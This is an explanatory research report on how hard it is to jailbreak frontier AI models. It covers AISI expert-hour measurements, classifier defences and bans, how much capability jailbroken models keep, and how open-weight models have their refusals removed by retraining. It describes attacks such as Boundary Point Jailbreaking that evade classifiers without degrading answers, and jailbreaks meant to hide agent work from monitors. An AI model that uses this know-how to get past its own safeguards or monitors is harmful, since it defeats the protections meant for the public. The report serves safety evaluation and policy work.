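### Expert hours, 2025 to 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023 and records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that they found one in every system they tested. In December 2025, the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time needed had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours, for models about six months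 apart.

Those hours were for the kinds of harm that developers had worked hardest to prevent. Davies reports that AISI needed about 5 hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single figure for a model's robustness can therefore mislead, because someone seeking help with fraud may need only a thirtieth of the time that someone seeking help with bioterrorism would.

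Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort, because more capable models weren't noticeably harder to jailbreak. Scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This is evidence against the idea that models will become hard to misuse simply by becoming clever enough to see through an attacker's story.

The 2026 results don't continue the steep rise. Jailbreaking GPT-5.5 took six hours, and some jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were found "within hours", which is about as long as the best-defended model took in 2025. The comparison is rough because the 2026 figures concern cyberattacks and AISI's testers have had more practice. Davies stresses that attacks grow more sophisticated as defences improve, so an expert could probably do more in an hour in 2026 than in 2025. If so, a constant number of hours means that the safeguards have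 improved but attackers have kept up.

Expert hours also measure only the work of finding a jailbreak, which other people may then be able to use without repeating it. A universal jailbreak works until the developer fixes it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find one publish it on X. They partly blame developers, because only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and researchers who report weapons-related ones must sign agreements that bar them from discussing their findings even after a fix. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Safeguards that take experts six hours to get past give much more protection if the developer fixes the jailbreak the same day than if it circulates for months.

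### Layers, false alarms and bans

The two models that withstood FAR.AI's test come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both spent more than a year building layered defences. In May 2025 Anthropic deployed classifiers designed to stop universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI followed with a multilayered system in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a recent version, which combines refusal training with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Further checks scan certain conversations and block unsafe outputs, while other automated systems search for suspicious patterns across many conversations. OpenAI also reserves the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities for trusted defenders. Before the launch, it used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent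 to running about 80 high-end AI chips for a year.

Layered safeguards help most when the layers have different weaknesses. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If all three fail on the same attempts, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer. Real systems fall between these extremes. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, which summarises a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, mentions tests in which layered protections collapsed under attacks that took account of every filter.

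A developer can also add a safety margin by having the filters block requests that are close to forbidden ones. An attacker then has to disguise his request much more thoroughly, which usually makes it less useful to him. The margin also causes false alarms, which can far outnumber the attacks caught because attackers are so rare. If one request in 100,000 is a serious attempt at harm, and a filter catches 95% of these while wrongly blocking 0.5% of harmless requests, then out of ten million requests it will block 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, so more than 99.8% of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

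The cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this creates friction for harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This trade-off is probably harder to make in cybersecurity than in biology, because defenders of computer networks need to find the same flaws as attackers, while few customers have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous. This may be one reason why testers keep finding universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks.

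Detection matters even when blocking fails, because an attacker has to send many requests to find a jailbreak. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 of FAR.AI's random candidates was universal. An attacker who tried each candidate on eight requests about weapons or hacking would send well over a hundred requests on average before he found a universal one. On a model where fewer than three candidates in 1,000 work, he would send more than 2,600 on average. A developer who reviews accounts would have many chances to notice these requests.

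The same arithmetic applies to bans as to projects that a single failure can end. Suppose that one attempt in 20 gets past the safeguards. With 50 attempts and no consequences for failure, an attacker has a 92% chance of success. If one failure in five gets him banned, his chance of succeeding before a ban is 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about 21%. He can open another account, so the protection depends on how hard the developer makes that. A ban can't take back an answer he already has, but it can interrupt a project that needs months of help, and the developer may be able to tell the police.

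Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that identifying misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model. A reviewer can take time to examine hundreds of requests from one account together, and can sometimes compare them with an attack that has happened. They add that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. But they complained that developers published too little for outsiders to tell how well monitoring worked. FAR.AI's cost estimates don't help here because they leave out the risk of a ban.

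### What filters cannot do in principle

*A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (Shumailov, 2023) summarises a paper by Shumailov, Glukhov and others, which argues that no filter can reliably detect every text with a forbidden meaning. Part of the argument rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will ever finish. If an instruction to delete the user's files is added to the end of a program, it runs only if the original program finishes. A filter that could always tell whether the combined program deletes the files could therefore also tell whether the original program finishes, which Turing showed is impossible in general. Since language models write programs, no filter can be perfect for everything they write.

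The paper also points out that individually harmless parts can form a harmful whole. A filter that checks each message separately may have no reason to block any of them. Shumailov concludes that harmfulness may depend more on how someone intends to use information than on the information itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. They write that a phishing email is just an ordinary email. It might remind the recipient of a deadline and ask them to open a link, and only the page behind the link is malicious. The model never sees that page, so it can't refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write legitimate ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of biological weapons, because most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about biology in general. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used,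 such as sexual images of children.

A proof that no filter is right in every case doesn't show how often a good filter is wrong, or how much an attacker has to spend to find its mistakes. The proof rules out only a filter with no missed attacks and no false alarms, so developers can also choose to accept false alarms. The same theorem applies to virus scanners, which people still find worth running. It also applies equally to Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, yet FAR.AI's costs for getting past their safeguards differ by a factor of more than 200.

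This reply works less well against the point about missing context. A fraudster who asks for a polite email about a deadline doesn't have to get past any safeguard, so making safeguards harder to break won't affect him. Protection against such harms has to come from elsewhere, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend improving existing email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. But when someone requests the details of a chemical weapon, the answer itself is dangerous. FAR.AI chose half of its requests because an innocent reading was unlikely. The strength of a hosted model's safeguards is therefore more informative about harms that depend on a few specialised answers than about harms that consist of ordinary work done for a bad purpose.

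### Moving to a weaker model

If one company refuses to help an attacker, he can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race to find a model that will help him before he gives up or attracts attention. If several models are good enough for his purpose, he only has to pay for the one that is cheapest to break. In FAR.AI's figures for chemical weapons, that is Grok 4.5, at $102, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on their defences. For biology, the random search found no cheap way to break any of the four models, so switching between them would not have helped an attacker who used that method.

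If only the most capable model can do what the attacker needs, and it is also the best defended, the weaknesses of other models don't help him. OpenAI relies on a version of this reasoning when it offers customers a less capable model after a refusal. But this protection lasts only until a poorly defended competing model becomes as capable. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their companies' flagship models when they were tested.

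Timm and colleagues conclude that the developers with the weakest safeguards should catch up, which they say requires no scientific breakthrough because other companies already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. FAR.AI's minimal standard requires only those defences. If xAI and Google met it, the price of the cheapest universal jailbreak on these four models might rise from $58 to over $14,000 for an attacker using FAR.AI's static methods. That would deter many people, but probably not an organised criminal group and certainly not a state.

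Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". He grants that safeguards on hosted models are "modestly effective" but thinks defenders won't win the arms race with attackers soon, if ever, and he advises governments to concentrate on limiting the damage from misuse. OpenAI is more hopeful. It argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain, so an attacker who gets past one still faces others.

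OpenAI's and Rescorla's positions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI says its safeguards focus on making malicious use at scale harder, which is a more modest goal than preventing all misuse by experts. AISI's results support Rescorla's view of sophisticated users, since a group with a few hours of expert work available has so far been able to get past the safeguards. The results don't refute OpenAI's claim about the whole chain of steps in an attack, because experts in a test don't have to escape detection for months while carrying one out. But OpenAI's barriers apply only to the steps for which the attacker uses its models. Rescorla expects that well-funded attackers who can't use hosted models will at worst have to run open-weight ones on their own computers, with results slightly behind the best available.

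## Tests of how capable a model remains once its safeguards are bypassed

A model may give poor answers even after a jailbreak gets past its safeguards. Souly, Lu and colleagues (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak that other researchers had reported worked 43% of the time against GPT-4. The original paper showed the beginning of what looked like instructions for a bomb. Souly and colleagues read GPT-4's full answers and found them mostly vague or incoherent, with nothing that would help anyone make explosives.

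Souly and colleagues point out that a jailbreak succeeds only if the model is both willing and able to give a useful answer. Many earlier testers had counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues' scoring method gives a refusal zero, and gives any other answer the average of two marks, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. They also had people rate answers from 0 to 1. A simple search for refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than those ratings.

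They then ran two experiments with 37 jailbreaks to separate a model's ability from its willingness. In one, they sent harmful requests to a model already retrained to stop refusing, so a jailbreak could affect only the quality of its answers. In the other, they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions altered with the same jailbreaks. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers the most. A likely reason is that the model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer.

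An attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would still have done very well, scoring at least 0.95 on all three mainstream models that Souly and colleagues tested. But he would have to recognise the best answer. That was feasible here because they had chosen requests to which anyone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, but recognising the best instructions for synthesising a nerve agent would be much harder.

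Anthropic's tests also suggest that many attacks produce little of use. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers gave a model with no safety training a random sample of the prompts that testers had used against the paper's safeguards. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. Only about 16% succeeded, even with no trained refusals to overcome. Some of the prompts were presumably failed experiments, so a finished jailbreak would probably do better.

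### Harmless questions that a model refuses

It is hard to measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's capability on truly harmful tasks. Only an expert can judge whether a bomb design would work, and the conclusive test would be to build the bomb. Outside researchers also rarely have access to the same model without its safeguards, so they can't tell whether the jailbreak caused a poor answer or the model couldn't have done better.

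Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and mathematics problems from primary school to competition level. They gave some models a standing instruction to refuse the subject and further trained others to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the refusals Anthropic had already trained into it. As a control, they reworded the same problems to be about things like unicorns and magic potions, to check whether odd subject matter alone confused the model.

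They then applied eight jailbreaks, measured accuracy on five benchmarks, and defined the jailbreak tax as

(accuracy of the original model − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy of the original model.

The tax covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so a jailbreak that often fails to get an answer can still have a low tax. The worst loss was 92%. A loss of that size takes Llama 3.1 70B from solving about 94% of the primary-school problems to about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, with its real safety training, the worst loss was 26%, even though some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time.

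Other jailbreaks barely reduced the model's accuracy. Retraining a model to answer again restored nearly all of its accuracy, as did telling it to ignore the instruction to refuse. Refusal training had therefore left the model's knowledge intact, and the losses came from particular jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that got answers more often also did not reliably get better ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) later tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and also found substantial losses, which differed considerably between the two.

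Souly and colleagues had ranked the attack that most reduced accuracy on the primary-school problems as one of the two most effective. The two studies used different tasks, and their scoring may explain much of the contrast. Souly and colleagues gave higher scores to specific, convincing answers, while Nikolić and colleagues checked answers against a key. A novice who wants to make a weapon has no answer key, so he could spend months following a convincing wrong answer.

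### Smaller losses in stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. The loss was about as large for the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, as for the one with 8 billion. A year later, four researchers at Anthropic concluded that more capable models do lose less, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, including outsiders who had submitted them to Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

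The questions came from five multiple-choice science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. An attacker could find the best way by practising on harmless questions. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy under the 28 jailbreaks | Absolute loss (percentage points) | Relative loss |
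|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

The absolute loss is the difference between the two accuracies, and the relative loss is that difference as a share of the original accuracy. Haiku 4.5 fell from 61.2% to 40.8%, an absolute loss of 20.4 percentage points and a relative loss of about 33%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, dividing the 7.1-point loss by the original 83.6% gives 8.5%. The table has 7.7% because Zhu and colleagues calculate the relative loss on each benchmark and then average the five results.

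Neither figure directly measures how useful the jailbroken model is. At maximum effort, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored 76.5%, well above Sonnet 4.5 and about one point below Opus 4.5, both without jailbreaks. An attacker who accepted the average loss would therefore have been set back by roughly one model generation. That comparison favors the newer model, since Opus 4.5 didn't get the extra thinking time. Without extra thinking time, the two Opus models lost almost the same share of their accuracy, so the final drop in that share to 7.7% seems to come more from longer thinking than from the newer model.

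Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss came from one benchmark. On questions about planning DNA cloning experiments, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a relative loss of about 25%, while its average loss on the other four benchmarks was 3.5%. The models' scores on the cloning questions without a jailbreak are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the benchmark had only 33 questions. Each question would then be worth about three percentage points, so this exception is based on very little data.

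Multiple-choice tests also understate how much capability a model loses, because guessing among four options gets 25% right. On the biosecurity questions, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores raises that loss to 47%. The same correction barely affects Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, whose loss on those questions rises from 2.3% to 3.2%. Correcting for guessing therefore widens the gap between weak and strong models.

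The two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both used biosecurity questions from the same collection. Without a jailbreak, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Nikolić and colleagues tested, answered 82.8% correctly, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model Zhu and colleagues tested, answered 82.2% correctly. The jailbreak tax may begin to shrink only above that level. This fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation. In the transcripts they examined, accuracy depended heavily on whether the model had understood the disguised request (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 understood several requests that Haiku 4.5 did not. But the studies also used mostly different jailbreaks, which could account for some of the disagreement.

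### The attack that costs almost nothing

An average over 28 jailbreaks shows how an attacker would fare by picking one at random. A sensible attacker would look for one that gets past the filters and leaves the model's abilities intact, but most of the 28 fail to do at least one of these. Zhu and colleagues tried each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers. Some complex jailbreaks got between half and nine-tenths of the requests past the classifier but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Most of the others got almost no requests through.

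The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and colleagues published in 2026. It got 92% to 100% of the requests past the classifier and reduced accuracy by less than 5% on all three models. On Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the reduction was 2%. Zhu and colleagues compared 135 variants of this attack and found no trade-off between fooling the classifier more thoroughly and preserving the model's ability (r = −0.07).

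These figures are rough, because the 92% rate comes from only 25 requests, two of which failed. They also apply only to the classifier Anthropic was using at the time. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on harmless questions and didn't check the quality of the answers to the 25 harmful requests. Still, one attack like this is enough to show that evading strong filters needn't make the answers worse. It doesn't show how many people could find or run such an attack, and the price of a jailbreak already varies enormously between hosted models.

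### Recall, reasoning and long tasks

The accuracy lost to a jailbreak depends on the task as well as the model. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark requires by comparing a model's accuracy when it answers immediately and when it can reason first. Reasoning added only about 1 percentage point on the biosecurity questions, which mostly test recall, but 25 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, jailbroken models lost 12.0% of their accuracy on the biosecurity questions and 21.8% on the science questions.

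This pattern is only suggestive, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, because five benchmarks can differ in many other ways. Nikolić and colleagues found no similar pattern when they moved from easy to hard mathematics problems. Two of their attacks reduced the model's accuracy most on the primary-school problems, although one of them still removed over 80% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems. The two sets of results are somewhat inconsistent, although a harder problem doesn't necessarily require a longer chain of reasoning.

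If jailbreaks impair reasoning more than recall, they should impair performance on long agent tasks even more, because small errors add up. Suppose a jailbreak lowers a model's success rate per step from 99% to 97%. Its chance of answering a single question correctly falls by only about 2%, but its chance of completing the 20-step job from the earlier examples falls from 82% to 54%, a loss of about a third.

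*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the first large test of whether jailbroken models remain capable, found almost no loss. It contains 110 malicious tasks for agents, each with a harmless counterpart. One task is to find a forger and order a fake passport, and its counterpart is to find a consulate and report a lost passport. On the tasks it didn't refuse, a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on the harmless versions. GPT-4o scored 84.2%, compared with 89.9%. In a separate set of runs, taking the best of five attempts raised GPT-4o's average score on the malicious tasks from 70.7% to 83.7%, partly by getting around refusals.

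These tasks were easy, however. Each required two to eight simulated tools, and Andriushchenko and colleagues stress that the tasks test basic competence rather than the ability to carry out a whole crime. They also measured the loss under only one jailbreak.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a much harder preliminary experiment, in which they gave an agent 30 open-ended biology research tasks. The agent had to use tools, delegate work to other agents and write up an answer. It ran on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, so the scores reflect only its ability. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, its score fell by an average of 40% in relative terms, to about 35%. The same model lost between 8% and 15% on single questions.

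Individual jailbreaks varied widely around this average, from 1.7% for the least damaging to 75.6% for the most damaging. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure whether the least damaging one would get past a monitor during a long task. Boundary Point Jailbreaking did far more damage here than on single questions, but they attribute this to a poor fit with the agent's instructions, which an attacker could probably fix. So 40% may be too high for an attacker who adapts his methods to agents. It may also be too low, because some of the jailbreaks were supposed to hide the agent's work, but the agent left a quarter to three-quarters of its steps visible. Hiding all of them might have reduced its performance further.

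There are few other measurements to compare this with. *SoK* (September 2026), a survey of jailbreaks against agents, observes that earlier surveys focused on single exchanges with a model and judged safety mainly by the final response. That approach leaves out most of what happens when an agent works for hours, including the mistakes it makes and corrects.

### Whether a safety case can count on the loss

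Zhu and colleagues recommend that nobody discount the help a jailbroken model gives without testing that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task. They advise against including the jailbreak tax in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. A developer might want to include it to argue that anyone who gets past the safeguards will reach a model too impaired to help them much.

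Their evidence has obvious weaknesses. They tested only Claude models. They expect the trend to hold elsewhere, but call for others to replicate it on different models and in chemistry and nuclear physics. They used harmless multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for harmful work, and five of their ten ways of asking left the answer options undisguised. A real attacker wouldn't have answer options to send, and would need the model to write a complete procedure rather than pick a letter from A to D.

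Anthropic was testing its own models, but the result removes an argument it could have used in its own defence, so it is less open to the usual worry that a company will make its products look safer than they are. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't easily check the result. Nikolić and colleagues had asked developers to give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, and the agent experiment shows why such access is useful.

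Zhu and colleagues' advice still seems right, because a safety case has to hold against the attacker's best option. For questions and answers, that option reduced performance by 2% on the strongest configuration they tested, and newer models will probably lose no more. A large loss still looks plausible only on long agentic tasks, and a developer that measured one there could reasonably report it as a reason for some extra confidence. The developer would have to use attacks properly adapted to agents and repeat the measurement with every new model and every important new jailbreak.

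Like other kinds of unreliability, any remaining loss of capability will probably hinder novices more than experts. It will hardly affect anyone who can retrain the model, since retraining barely changed accuracy in Nikolić and colleagues' tests.

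## Models whose weights anyone can download

The well-funded attacker whom Rescorla describes can run an open-weight model on his own computers instead of using a hosted one, so nobody filters or logs his requests or closes his account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported people who had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight model Kimi K3, would have no way of noticing if someone did the same with it on a private machine.

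### Refusals on someone else's computer

Refusal training still works on a downloaded model until somebody undoes it with further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods of making refusals hard to remove are consistently defeated by a few hundred steps of retraining or fewer, where a step is one small adjustment to the model's parameters. Published costs are in the hundreds of dollars. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent about that much to make an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Many attackers don't need to pay for retraining, because other people have already posted "uncensored" versions of many open models, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes.

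Safeguard robustness means something different for downloadable models because only one person has to remove the refusals, and only once. Everyone else can copy the modified model, and the developer can't fix those copies as it would fix a jailbreak on a hosted model.

Removing a model's refusals also leaves its abilities intact, as Nikolić and colleagues found in their retraining tests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI removed almost all refusals from their company's open-weight model gpt-oss, and it still answered graduate-level science questions as well as before. Such a model's usefulness to an attacker therefore depends on how capable it was originally.

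Official tests of these models usually leave the refusals in place, so they show how much help someone can get with the least effort. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sent GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. The model refused most of them, and the best public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten practical tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

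Tests of rival models gave similar results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but these refusals barely slowed AISI's testers. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. An attacker who wants help with hacking may therefore have no refusals to remove.

### How far open models trail

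The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones (those available only through their developers) by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so the lag in months depends heavily on which releases one compares.

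Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week as Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. Epoch AI's margin of error for each model is wider than the gaps between their scores, so the average over several releases is more informative than any one comparison.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February. AISI also tests models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks,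 a lag of five months, but did worse on the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older and weaker than Opus 4.5.

Open models may thus trail further on long jobs than on short ones, as one would expect if small errors add up. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it can't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, such as biology, or assuming that open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking skill that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

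Newer measurements don't show the gap closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as high on a separate index of hacking skill as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Who measured, and when | Capability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
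| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The rows come from different tests, so the drop between AISI's two readings and the later rise to Epoch AI's may mean little. Such figures may also be too low or too high. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers often use open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the original, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

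Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, objects that Epoch AI and CAISI test models in a simple standard set-up rather than in the software they were trained to work with, which can make a large difference. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier reports that a company in Prague reproduced the few of Anthropic's hacking results that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller and cheaper model inside more sophisticated software. The table may therefore overstate how far behind a skilled attacker is.

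Kimi K3 is stronger than GLM-5.2 but far from the best. In the joint evaluation it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3's rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single success. If it is right and each attempt is independent, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But nobody was monitoring the simulated network, and in a real company the first few failures might well alert the security team.

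CAISI and AISI had switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. For an attacker who can't break the safeguards, the best model available may be the open-weight one, even if it scores much lower in the table.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Esvelt concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents "no matter how robustly safeguarded". That follows if safeguards only hide dangerous information in a model, because retraining makes it accessible again. O'Brien and colleagues tried to build models that did not contain such information in the first place.

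Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). Before training, a fast filter searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. Documents with at least two such terms went to a small classifier, which assessed their content and discarded the dangerous ones. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two such terms, between 8% and 9% of the total. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

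The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions, used as a proxy for the knowledge a weapon-maker would want. The filtered models knew little of it but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers also attacked the models by retraining them on text about biological threats. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

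Three hundred million tokens is the text of perhaps 2,000 books, or about 0.05% of the models' original training data. Retraining such a small model on that much text would take little computing power, so the protection comes mostly from how hard it is for an attacker to find and assemble the right material.

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it gets elsewhere. The filtered models could use the missing information when it was included with the question, as a search tool would do. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics helped against this, but no combination tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering should therefore hinder a novice who relies on the model for knowledge more than a trained biologist who already has the papers and wants help using them.

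The experiment also doesn't show how well filtering would work on a model the size of Kimi K3. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. And filtering is poorly suited to preventing hacking, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

Removing only part of the relevant training data seems to achieve little, even in biology. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several of the biology collections in the training data by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology. Half of a large collection probably still covers most facts more than once.

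### Retraining a model for harm before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which doesn't help much if people can retrain it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could train the model much further but couldn't build one like it from scratch. That budget is about 10,000 times the cost of removing refusals.

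Playing this attacker, they removed the model's refusals and trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser. They trained another version on hacking competitions. They compared the biology version with three Chinese open-weight models and a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

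The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It answered some written questions better than human experts but did worse than they did at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model didn't reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking, even after this training, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already did about as well as the gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

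This kind of test is much more informative than counting refusals. It helps prevent the release of a model that looks harmless only because nobody has tried hard to make it harmful. It can't account for better training methods or tools that appear after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. OpenAI also reached the verdict itself, on a model it wanted to release.

Judging each new model against other open models also lets small increases in danger add up. If every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the best open model already available, ten releases that each add 3 points to some test of dangerous ability will add 30 points without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed threshold such as "High" prevents this if developers keep to it. Open models have also become more capable since gpt-oss. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss scored 140.8 and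 o3 scored 147.3, while Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 within nine months of the gpt-oss release. OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss therefore doesn't apply to its successors from other companies.

Few developers test their open models thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. The White House runs voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk, but these don't appear to cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

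According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing and strengthening because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed that no Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It can check who uses its own service, but people who download the model can try to remove any restriction built into it by retraining, as they can with any other refusal.

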